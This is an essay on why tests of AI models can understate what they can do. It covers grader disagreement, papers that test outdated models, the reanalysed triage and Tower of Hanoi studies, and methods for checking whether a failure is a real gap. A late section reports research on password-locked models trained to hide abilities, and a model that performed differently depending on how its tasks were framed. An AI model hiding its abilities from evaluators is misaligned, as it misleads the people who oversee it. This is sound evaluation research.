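When two practitioners judged the same pair of GDPval deliverables, they agreed 70.8% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. If they had picked winners at random, they would have agreed 50% of the time.

This limits what a score can show. Suppose that every comparison has a right verdict and that each grader reaches it with probability *p*, independently. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

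*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.708

which gives *p* ≈ 0.82. A model whose work was better every single time would then win only 82% of its comparisons, and one whose work was always worse would still win 18%.

Actual scores fall slightly outside that range. GPT-4o got 12.5% and GPT-5.5 got 84.9%, partly because ties count in the model's favour and partly because graders agree more often when one side is obviously worse. But the calculation shows why 100% is an unrealistic target. It also means the 15% of comparisons GPT-5.5 lost may include many in which its work was as good as the expert's.

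More graders help, up to a point. If three graders with *p* = 0.82 vote, the majority is right about 92% of the time. At the linguistics olympiad, jurors also had a marking scheme and discussed their differences. Neither voting nor discussion removes a preference that all the graders share, such as one for attractive slides, and matters of taste may have no right verdict.

Using an AI model as the judge does not avoid the problem, because researchers still need human verdicts to show that it judges well. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with practitioners 65.7% of the time, only five percentage points less than practitioners agreed with one another. It was less reliable on work by strong OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers.

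Expert disagreement is even harder to deal with when the task itself is to make a judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better proposal in 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, and the paper estimates that people would match them 77% of the time. Guessing would match 50% of the labels, so the model had covered a little over a third of the distance from guessing to estimated human performance.

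The test used 92 pairs, so the margin of error on a model's score is about ten percentage points, and even the best model may have been little better than chance. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. Models can prove famous conjectures, but they apparently still cannot predict which research proposals experts will prefer.

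It is less certain that they are bad at judging research. If the people who made the labels were about as reliable as those expected to match them, some of the labels would be wrong, and a perfect judge would score about 87% by the same calculation as for GDPval. A model that scored higher might only have learned these experts' habits. Finding out which proposals were better would require carrying them out, which takes far longer than labelling 92 pairs.

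## Research papers that report AI failing

Thousands of new research papers appear each year, and a doctor or official who wants to know what AI can do may read only the abstracts. None of the ten conference papers that Bowman sampled in 2021 had tested a model newer than summer 2019. In their 2026 audit, *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor looked for the same reliance on older models on a much larger scale.

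They searched OpenAlex, an index of academic work, for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. The search returned 112,303 records, and they kept the 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. They focused on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. A DeepSeek model extracted the details from each abstract, and from the full text of the 4,766 papers for which they could get it. The two researchers coded a sample themselves to check the model's output.

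### Three ways to fall behind

Gringras and Salahshoor compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, and sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. A paper that tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0 points) when Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9) was the best model available would have a gap of 7.9 points.

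They distinguish three reasons why a paper may understate what AI can do:

- The model is old, and better ones have come out since.
- The model has a stronger sibling. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus on the same day, so a paper that tested only Sonnet used a weaker model, though not an older one.
- The paper leaves out settings, such as whether the model could reason at length or use tools. The index gap does not include this, so they counted it separately.

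The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. About 17% of papers tested the best model. The gap grew by about four points a year while the best models improved by about 12.5, so the tested models improved only about two-thirds as fast as the best ones. In the first months of 2026, researchers still tested GPT-4o and GPT-4 most often.

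The gap did not grow steadily. Its median was 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. It probably dipped in 2024 because GPT-4, the most commonly tested model that year, was still close to the best.

### How much rests on guesses

Only 18.4% of the full texts give the date of the test. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Their result depends heavily on this assumption and a few others:

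| Papers and assumptions | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 10.45 |
| Undated tests took place on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Undated tests took place a year before publication | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 papers with a usable test date | 3.52 |
| "ChatGPT" means the best OpenAI model then in ChatGPT | 2.21 |
| Only journal articles | 12.63 |
| Only preprints | 2.91 |

The 3.52 needs no guessing about dates, but researchers who report their test date may also be more careful about choosing a model.

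Many abstracts identify the model only as "ChatGPT". The main analysis counts this as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which exaggerates the gap for some papers. Among 189 papers whose full text named the actual model, the assumption made 119 look further behind than they were and made no difference for the other 70. But assuming the best model would understate the gap, because many researchers used an older one. The gap is positive under every assumption tested, so its existence is much better established than its size.

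The figure for weaker siblings is even more sensitive to small changes in the data. Among the 4,014 papers whose model had a stronger sibling released within 90 days, the median shortfall was 12.63 points. Most of these papers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of GPT-4, and the data lists the two models' release dates as exactly 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4's release by one day, to the date OpenAI gives, puts those papers outside the 90-day window and lowers the median to 8.54 points.

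The full texts often omit the model's settings. Of those on models that can reason at length, 21.2% state whether reasoning was on. Only 5.6% of those on models that can use tools state whether the model had any, and about 1% report every setting that applies.

Gringras and Salahshoor also expected papers with negative conclusions to use weaker models than papers with positive ones, but found no clear difference (−0.29 points, 95% confidence interval −0.79 to 0.20). So there is no sign that critics in general choose old models to make AI look bad. Papers that report AI succeeding are also out of date, but their findings usually remain true of newer models, while findings of failure often don't.

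### From one small model to "AI"

Gringras and Salahshoor describe an invented but typical paper from 2026. In it, researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model from 2024, on written descriptions of patients. They give it no worked examples, tools or web search, and it does not reason before answering. They leave the model's exact version out of the methods section and write in the abstract that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A weekend later, a headline reads "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who sees both the abstract and the headline concludes that language models cannot diagnose patients. The researchers have reported their result accurately and the doctor's conclusion is reasonable given the wording, but nobody has told her which model was tested or how it was run.

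They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models in general, and that the odds of this rise by about 23% with each year of publication. Such a conclusion can be justified. A paper that tests several of the best models supports a general claim better than one that tests GPT-4o mini, and the 52.5% includes both. A stricter count includes only papers that tested a model at least 12 points behind, used weak or unreported settings, and drew a general conclusion without comparing the model with people. These made up 8.9% of papers in the fields where they expected a human comparison.

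The audit did not trace how any actual result spread, but there are real examples. *Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Physicians in General Medical Knowledge* reports that AI did not beat doctors on questions about children's medicine. It cites "recent studies" in support, including one in which ChatGPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 chatbot model, misdiagnosed 83% of 100 children's cases. It therefore uses a result for one model as evidence about AI and paediatrics.

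In a more prominent case, Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test of ChatGPT Health in February 2026, the month after OpenAI launched it. In the test, ChatGPT Health failed to send patients to the emergency department in 52% of emergencies. Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, announced the study in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), and the American Academy of Family Physicians covered it in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Both articles name ChatGPT Health, but a reader who saw only the headlines would think that researchers had tested medical AI in general.

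### The triage failure on other models

Gringras and Salahshoor stress that how far a tested model lagged behind the best one does not show how wrong a paper's finding is. They reran none of the tests, so they cannot say how many published failures would disappear with a better model or better settings.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reran the triage test in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The 52% came from only four written cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Each had 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender, and ChatGPT Health got 33 of the 64 wrong.

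They gave two other models the original asthma and ketoacidosis prompts that describe symptoms but include no test results. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 versions. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in seven of the 16 asthma versions and nine of the 16 ketoacidosis versions, so it failed half the time, about as often as ChatGPT Health had.

This doesn't show that newer models have fixed the problem, or that Claude lacks the ability. GPT-5.2 came out before ChatGPT Health, which the researchers could not test because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. They also ran GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning and Opus without it.

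In a second experiment, they gave six models one version of each of the study's 60 cases, with reasoning turned on wherever they could control it. Every model, including Opus, got the ketoacidosis cases right every time. But on the asthma case without test results, eight of the 12 answers recommended less urgent care than the answer key required. The asthma failure is therefore the better candidate for a real gap, though errors in the answer key may explain part of it. A clinician reviewed 15 disputed answers from across the experiment, and the clinician's own choice fell within the key's accepted range for only six.

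Across all 60 cases, the six models scored 81.8% and ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0%, so there is little sign of general progress either.

OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, Pulse Today reported. The original prompts required the recommendation to be a single letter and forbade clarifying questions. On a new asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. On the original emergencies, however, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that the six models gave insufficiently urgent advice 17% of the time with the original prompts and 50% of the time when patients wrote naturally and the models answered freely. All of the insufficiently urgent free answers recommended being seen the same day, which was scored as too slow. OpenAI was right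 that the format matters, but more natural conversation did not eliminate the failure.

### Old questions, newer models

Exam questions allow a simpler comparison because researchers can give the same ones to old and new models. In *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams*, GPT-4 answered 69.7% of 702 questions correctly and o3 answered 93.6%.

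*Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions* also shows how GPT-5 did on the questions that an older model, GPT-4o, had missed. GPT-4o got 63 of 209 questions on kidney medicine wrong, and GPT-5 answered 44 of those (about 70%) correctly. GPT-5 also missed seven questions that GPT-4o had got right. Some of the 19 questions that both models missed may reflect real gaps, but others could come from bad luck or a faulty answer key. Some of the improvement could come from contamination, since both sets of questions come from existing exam-preparation material.

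A failure can disappear without a new model. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests whether models can apply rules with chains of exceptions, including rules from construction insurance. Earlier versions of the paper reported several failures by leading models that did not recur six weeks later with the same prompt and harness. On a harder set of 20 cases, Claude Opus 4.7 still failed two and GPT-5.4 failed one. Those numbers are too small to show how large the remaining problem is, but the paper includes the test software so others can repeat the test.

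Results from obsolete models can still be useful. Reiter (2026), in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting*, argues that if several of these models fail in the same way, the technology may have a fundamental limitation. That is a good reason to investigate, but models of the same age can also share a weakness that newer models don't have. In the nephrology test, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash both missed about a third of the questions, and newer models from both companies did much better.

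Differential diagnosis, which means listing the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms, is a stronger candidate for a lasting weakness. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* found that models often failed more than 80% of these questions, although they usually got the final diagnosis right. But an answer counted as a failure unless it was completely correct, so a list that missed one disease scored the same as a useless one. Rerunning the test on newer models with partial credit would help show whether they struggle to think of alternatives or only to produce a perfect list.

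### Why researchers test old models

For *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) examined 11,628 records of medical papers and measured the time between a model's release and the paper's publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. The median was 21 months for randomised trials and three months for preprints. The researchers think that the choice of model contributes more to this gap than slow publication does.

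Among studies of model families that developers were still updating, trials were no further behind than the rest. Trials lagged more overall because 62% of them had tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. The paper concludes that researchers could fix the problem by choosing newer models.

This conclusion seems too strong. A team that began a trial of GPT-3.5 in 2023, when it was widely used, and published in 2025 would count as having tested a discontinued model, even though the model may have been a sensible choice when the trial began. The comparison also includes only 22 trials of models still under development. The suggestion that trials should treat the model as a replaceable part is useful either way, because it would let a team switch to a newer model before the trial begins.

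Money and access also limit which models researchers test. Gringras and Salahshoor note that a leading reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a cheaper model from the same company. They did not measure how much of the gap this explains.

### A checklist for capability claims

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. It covers the exact model and test date, why the researchers chose that model over related ones, how they set it up, and how many times they ran each question. It also covers whether the conclusions match the evidence, which would apply to a paper that tests one model and draws conclusions about AI in general.

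They want journals to reject a paper without review if it fails any of three items:

- the exact model identifier
- whether the claim is about the best AI available, AI in ordinary use or one class of model
- whether reasoning was on, if the model has such a setting

They estimate that this information would take about two sentences. The invented diagnosis paper would have to name the version of GPT-4o mini and state that its claim concerns small, cheap models. The third item would not apply, because GPT-4o mini has no reasoning mode. The proposal is unfinished. A separate specification for the same checklist would instead reject papers that omit the model version or the test date, and the two researchers say they have not yet reconciled the rules.

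Gringras and Salahshoor opened their checklist to public comment for 60 days, but nobody appears to have published a response. Bin Tareaf and colleagues do not discuss the checklist, but their findings suggest that another one may achieve little unless journals enforce it. Medical reporting guidelines already require the model version, yet only half of the randomised trials that named a model gave enough detail to identify it. On whether existing guidelines are enough, Gringras and Salahshoor say that these mostly cover clinical trials and prediction tools, and leave out settings such as reasoning mode. They would rather add their items to those guidelines than have a separate checklist.

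Better reporting would make old results easier to interpret, but it would not give researchers access to newer models. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), a study of how models choose between physicians, had no API access to the leading models when it collected its data. It instead tried four Claude models on 50 of its questions through a coding tool, and disclosed that the tool had added its own instructions and used different settings. It then archived forecasts of how these models would do in the full study, so that anyone who later runs it properly can check whether the small trial was a good guide.

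## How to test whether a failure is a real gap

A paper that satisfies the VERSIO-AI checklist lets readers see how its researchers ran a test, but it does not explain why the model failed. To find that out, a tester has to rule out the other possible causes. Ten steps can rule out most of them, and they are listed roughly from least to most effort.

1. Check that the task has a solution and that the answer key is right, because no model can pass an impossible test.
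2. Write down the exact model, the date and the settings, so that other people can repeat the test.
3. Use the strongest current model, with reasoning and tools switched on. A weaker model's failure is poor evidence about the best one.
4. Repeat each attempt, because a single failure may be bad luck.
5. Vary the wording, the input format and the harness, in case the model had trouble with those and not with the task.
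6. Supply whatever the model needs before it can start, such as the results of earlier steps.
7. Give competent people the same task under the same conditions. Without their score there is nothing to measure a gap against.
8. Where the developer allows it, train the model briefly on solved examples, which can bring out an ability that prompts miss.
9. Write fresh variants of the task, so that neither a memorised answer nor a few odd items decide the result.
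10. Run everything again when the next model comes out.

A tester can stop once the model reliably succeeds on questions it cannot have seen, because that disproves the claim that it can't do the task.

### The river that nobody could cross

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely reported study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), shows what can happen when researchers skip the first step. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on four puzzles that they could make gradually larger.

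Two of the puzzles caused most of the argument. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another agent unless their own agent is there too. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can't go on top of a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed.

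On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, although they were still far below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Shojaee and colleagues had given the larger groups a boat with three seats, but six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that size. A model that correctly said a puzzle was impossible would have scored zero on it.

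*River Crossing Problems* (2018) had already proved this for the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, whose rules are slightly looser, so anything impossible there is also impossible in the actors' version. Its method, which lists every arrangement the rules allow and works out which ones boat trips can connect, also works as a general check. With four pairs and two seats, there are 26 legal arrangements. The start is in a connected group of 11 and the finish is in a different group, so no series of crossings can get from one to the other. A short program can run this check on a puzzle of this size before anyone gives the puzzle to a model.

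Lawsen's other main objection was that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the models to write out. At about ten tokens a move, a solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so puzzles with 13 or more disks would not fit within the 64,000-token limit. But the models were already failing at seven or eight disks, where the list of moves takes at most about 2,600 tokens. An earlier version of the reply assumed that models rewrite the full list at every step of their reasoning, which would have used up the limit at around seven disks. Lawsen dropped this assumption after readers pointed out that models don't do this.

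He also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though he ran few trials. Textbooks contain such programs, so this shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out move by move.

Shojaee and colleagues then revised the paper. They removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. Models had mostly failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, their first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before they could have run out of space. Giving them the method in the prompt had not helped.

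The two sides therefore agree that the models could produce a correct method for solving the Tower of Hanoi but could not reliably write out a long solution. They disagree about whether that is a failure of reasoning.

### What the reruns kept

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times for each size, using only solvable crossings. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. It also easily solved the small puzzles with a two-seat boat, the size Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs. So the failures at three pairs, on which the revised paper relies, were not common to all reasoning models of the time. Four or five pairs in a three-seat boat remained hard.

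The Tower of Hanoi result held up better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position the model had reached. The model still failed at around eight disks, although no single answer was long. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make each move through a tool that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The models did worse than when they wrote out the whole solution, and often got stuck in loops. These were single runs, so the exact puzzle sizes at which they failed mean little.

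A different harness removed the limit. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used a fresh model call for every move and repeated the call until one answer was a set number of votes ahead. It discarded badly formed replies, which tend to contain other mistakes. The system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error, and it did not need the most advanced reasoning models.

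The arithmetic of voting explains how this is possible. Suppose that one call gives the right move with probability *p* and that all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. The chance that the right move is the first to get *k* votes ahead is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.99, a model without voting would almost certainly make a mistake within a few hundred moves. If each move required a lead of three votes, the model would complete all million moves without a mistake about 34% of the time, and with a lead of four, about 99% of the time.

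Meyerson and colleagues divided the puzzle into single moves beforehand, so their result applies to a system that includes their own planning. It is still strong evidence against a fixed limit at eight disks.

Small errors can also explain why accuracy falls so suddenly. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently, it solves the puzzle with eight disks 77% of the time, with ten disks 36% and with 12 disks 2%, even though it is equally good at each move. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, refine this explanation for a class of repetitive tasks that includes the Tower of Hanoi. They found that a constant, independent error rate fits the data badly. They then tried a formula in which small errors build up over the length of the task until they push the model to a wrong token. It fitted most of their eight tasks well, though it failed completely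 on one. They present it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses.

Several reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably write out a few hundred moves that each depended on the one before. This is the part of the original finding that still holds. It is useful to know about those models, but it is a much narrower limitation than a barrier to reasoning.

### Which model, and with which settings

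A typical model's result can greatly understate what the best model can do. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) scored 25 models on 718 simulated conversations with people in a suicidal crisis, using criteria written by clinicians. The median model met 46% of the criteria for calming the situation, while the top model met 75%. On the criteria for telling users about the limits of what a chatbot can offer, the median was 8% and the best score was 85%. Testing only a mid-ranked model would have shown a large gap that another company had already mostly closed.

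The effect of settings is less predictable. *CT0* (2026), a paper on AI for cybersecurity, compared two large models with reasoning at its maximum and with reasoning off. One solved 97 of 171 subtasks with reasoning and 96 without, and the other solved 93 both ways. The first model completed more whole challenges with reasoning (17 of 40, compared with 13), but it had only one attempt at each, so the difference could easily be luck. Elsewhere reasoning has made a large difference, so it is safer to run a sample both ways than to assume either result.

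### How much a run of failures can prove

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is exactly 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n* for large *n*

Any higher success rate would produce such an unbroken run of failures less than one time in 20.

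| Failures in a row | Upper bound on the success rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

One failure is weak evidence that a model can't do a task, and even ten in a row are consistent with a model that succeeds a quarter of the time. In the Apple study, DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi on 18% of attempts. A tester who tried five times would have had a 37% chance of seeing only failures.

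The bound holds only for the conditions of the test. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) asked three models for stories and practical advice a total of 300 times. None of the replies solved a problem through divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or anything similar. (Shigemura gives an upper bound of 1.2%, rather than the 1% in the table, because he used a two-sided interval.) But when he asked the same models for examples of such solutions, they gave them in 75 of 90 trials. Listing examples is easier than writing a story around one, and Shigemura judged all the replies himself. Even so, a tester would have been wrong to take the zero as evidence that the models couldn't produce such solutions.

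Repeated attempts at the same sentence are not independent, because a model that fails on a sentence once will often fail on it again. Five attempts at each of 20 sentences make 100 attempts, but they do not justify a bound of 3% for all sentences of that kind. For that claim, *n* is closer to 20, which gives a bound of 14%.

### Counting one success among many

Researchers often report pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The obvious estimate puts the measured success rate, *p*, into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When *p* is measured from few attempts, this estimate is too low on average, because an overestimate of *p* raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

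The usual estimator avoids this. A tester makes *n* attempts, at least as many as *k*, and counts the number *c* that are correct. The estimator is then the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain at least one correct answer:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. Suppose a model gets two of ten attempts right. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 56 of these contain no correct answer, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The simpler formula gives 67%.

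If all ten attempts fail, the estimator gives a pass@*k* of zero for every *k*, which looks far more certain than it is. Ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% per attempt, and therefore with a pass@5 of up to 78%. Any report of pass@*k* = 0 should include the upper bound.

Many attempts are useful only if something can pick out the correct one. A computer can do this for a program with good tests or a proof written in Lean. A field linguist who doesn't yet know what a sentence means can't tell which of 100 glosses is right, so having one correct gloss among them is nearly worthless.

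Correct answers can also come from guessing. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses would include the right one about 12% of the time. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* reports a pass@128 of 6.67% for one early-stage model on the 2025 exam, or two problems out of 30. Random guessing would do better on average, so the two successes are little evidence of mathematical ability.

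### Reading the failures and changing the harness

Before changing any settings, a tester should read some of the wrong answers. In another experiment from the same paper, further training seemed to damage a model's reasoning, and its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell by almost half, to 25.14. In its replies, the model often reached the right answer and then kept writing. The training had left out the signal that teaches a model where to stop. When the researchers restored that signal and used the same training data, the score rose to 66.44, well above its level before the further training.

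In its 2024 guidelines on elicitation, METR asks testers to separate failures that a developer could probably fix without much work, such as refusals and confusion about a tool, from failures that reflect the difficulty of the task. METR also recommends improving the prompt and harness on one set of tasks and measuring performance on another. Otherwise, a tester who tries 30 prompts on the same 12 questions may find only the prompt that happens to suit those questions.

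Changes in how teams ran the same 14-billion-parameter model doubled its score at the linguistics olympiad. But a more elaborate harness can also hurt, as it did in Su and colleagues' tests, where the models looped. Their harness gave the model the full history of moves, while each call in the million-move system included only what was needed for one move. This difference may explain why one harness hurt and the other helped, but the teams also used different models and only one used voting.

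### Supplying the earlier steps

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* tested 12 models that work with images and video, both unaided and when given the correct answers to the earlier steps.

| Kind of task | Accuracy unaided | With earlier answers supplied | Share of errors that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% | 49% |
| Spatial | 56% | 67% | 75% |
| Temporal | 46% | 61% | 72% |
| Cognitive | 41% | 72% | 46% |

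Without help, the models looked weakest at cognitive tasks. With help, they did better at these than at spatial and temporal tasks, where most of the errors remained, so the more persistent gaps were in judging space and time. Most of the improvement usually came from being given one earlier answer, which was rarely the one the models found hardest to work out for themselves.

The researchers also supplied wrong answers, a control worth copying in other tests. On cognitive tasks, 10 of the 12 models did somewhat better with wrong answers than with none. So part of the improvement may have come from seeing how to divide up the task, rather than from the information itself.

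For language tasks, the missing information is often a page of grammar. In LINGGYM, adding the gloss and explanation removed more than a third of one model's errors. Which help is fair depends on the claim being tested. Giving a model the analysis would invalidate a test of whether it can analyse an undescribed language.

### Giving people the same test

Human scores can be misleading when people had an easier version of the task than the models. In *DistressBench*, the clinicians' reference replies met 98.7% of the marking criteria, and the best model's replies met 88.4%. But an AI model had drafted each reference reply from the criteria, and a clinician who also had the criteria then revised it. The tested models never saw them. A fairer baseline would come from clinicians who read only the conversation and answered it straight away.

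Nobody in the Apple dispute seems to have given people the equivalent test of writing out 255 moves without pegs or disks and without checking their work. Many people who understand the puzzle would make a mistake. Until someone runs that comparison, the Tower of Hanoi result shows a limit of certain models but does not establish a capability gap.

### Models with a hidden ability

Even a careful tester may fail to find the right prompt. To learn how likely this is, researchers have trained models to hide an ability and then tried to recover it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes models that do a task well only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitate a much weaker model.

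Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples, worked well against these locks. A few high-quality solutions were often enough to restore the full ability. Training on one locked ability could even unlock others, including some with a different password. The method may be unreliable when nobody can write good solutions, for instance because the model is better at the task than anyone available. This is a serious limitation in research mathematics, where the best examples may not exist yet.

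*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) added models whose abilities were harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions, prompting still recovered the hidden ability, but directly adjusting the models' internal signals did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from models with the stronger lock. Repeated failures with different prompts are therefore weaker evidence of a gap when the model has to produce a long output than when it only has to choose an answer.

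Unlike ordinary testers, the researchers in these experiments know that the ability is there. When fine-tuning works on an ordinary model, it may have taught the model something new. The early-stage model had solved none of the 30 problems on the 2026 AIME in 128 attempts each, but solved eight after training on examples chosen to match its weaknesses. Its developers reasonably describe this as closing a real gap. The number of examples helps to show whether training taught an ability or brought out an existing one. A model that goes from zero to 80% on new sentences after training on 20 solved ones probably had most of the ability already, while one that needs 20,000 probably didn't.

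Many outside testers cannot fine-tune the leading models. They can put solved examples in the prompt instead, which is a weaker test but much better than none.

A model may also put less effort into a task it can do. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that, on matched tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under one framing and about 16% under another. Someone who saw only the lower score would have underestimated what the model could do. A simple check is to give the model matched tasks under two or more neutral descriptions of their purpose and report any difference.

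### Fresh variants

Familiar puzzles can make a model look less capable than it is, as well as more capable. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) took a puzzle about four people and a boat that holds 100 kg, and raised the limit to 300 kg. Everyone and their supplies now fit, so the answer is one crossing. Claude 3.5, a model from 2024, correctly added up the weights to 290 kg but still planned five trips. It had apparently recognised the original puzzle and answered that instead, so its mistake is poor evidence about whether it could plan a crossing.

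*GIM* (2026) changes the puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage in a similar way. The traveller also has a dove that provides 5 kg of lift, and the raft has a weight limit. The traveller can take the goat over first, come back, and then carry the wolf, the cabbage and the dove together, because the lift keeps the load within the limit. This takes three crossings instead of the classic seven. Four leading models averaged 0.796 out of 1 on this problem in May 2026, with partial credit for reasoning. Most of the time they were evidently doing more than repeating the classic answer.

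Good variants change one thing at a time. If a model fails on sentences with a certain verb ending but succeeds on otherwise similar sentences without it, the tester has learned that the ending is difficult for the model. The tester couldn't learn this from a set of unrelated hard sentences.

### From 0 of 12 to a claim: an invented example

Suppose that in December 2026 a linguist has unpublished field notes on a language that no grammar describes. She asks a current model to gloss 12 sentences, that is, to label each part of each word, and it gets all 12 wrong. The upper bound on its success rate is still 22%, and that is for one prompt with the default settings, so she can't yet conclude that AI cannot gloss undescribed languages.

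She asks a colleague who works on the same language to gloss the sentences independently. They disagree about two of them, one because of a typing error in the notes and one because the sentence has two readings. She drops both. Then she works through the other causes:

| What she changes | Sentences right |
|---|---|
| Nothing, after dropping two faulty items | 0 of 10 |
| Switches reasoning on and takes the most common of five answers | 2 of 10 |
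| Accepts either of two standard ways to separate the parts of a word | 4 of 10 |
| Adds her list of abbreviations and two pages of notes on verbs | 7 of 10 |

More than two thirds of the failures on the sound items have gone. The three that remain are all on sentences with a suffix that signals that the next clause has a different subject. That could be a coincidence, since it is easy to find something that three sentences share. So she works with a speaker of the language to write 40 new sentences, 20 with the suffix and 20 closely matched ones without it. She keeps the settings she has already chosen.

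The model glosses 18 of the 20 matched sentences correctly and none of the 20 with the suffix. Adding six solved examples to the prompt makes no difference. Four graduate students who don't know the language get the same notes, examples and time limit, and average 16 of 20 on the sentences with the suffix. She cannot fine-tune the model because its developer does not offer fine-tuning. A second leading model also fails all 20.

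Now she can justify a claim: "In December 2026, two leading models, with reasoning on and the same notes as the students, glossed none of 20 new sentences containing the different-subject suffix. Students averaged 16." The upper bound on each model's success rate for sentences like these is 14%, far below the students' 80%. She should add that nobody tried fine-tuning.

This claim is narrower than the one she nearly made, but more useful, because a developer could act on it and another linguist could try to refute it with a better prompt. The results of the first test had mostly reflected her answer key, her settings and the missing notes.

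### Why the verdict needs a date

Testers can't try everything, but they can reasonably call a failure a real gap when competent people succeed at the task, the best available models keep failing on new items with checked answers, and obvious changes to the test no longer improve the models' results. The evidence is stronger if the model does well on closely matched tasks, since that makes a general problem with the format unlikely.

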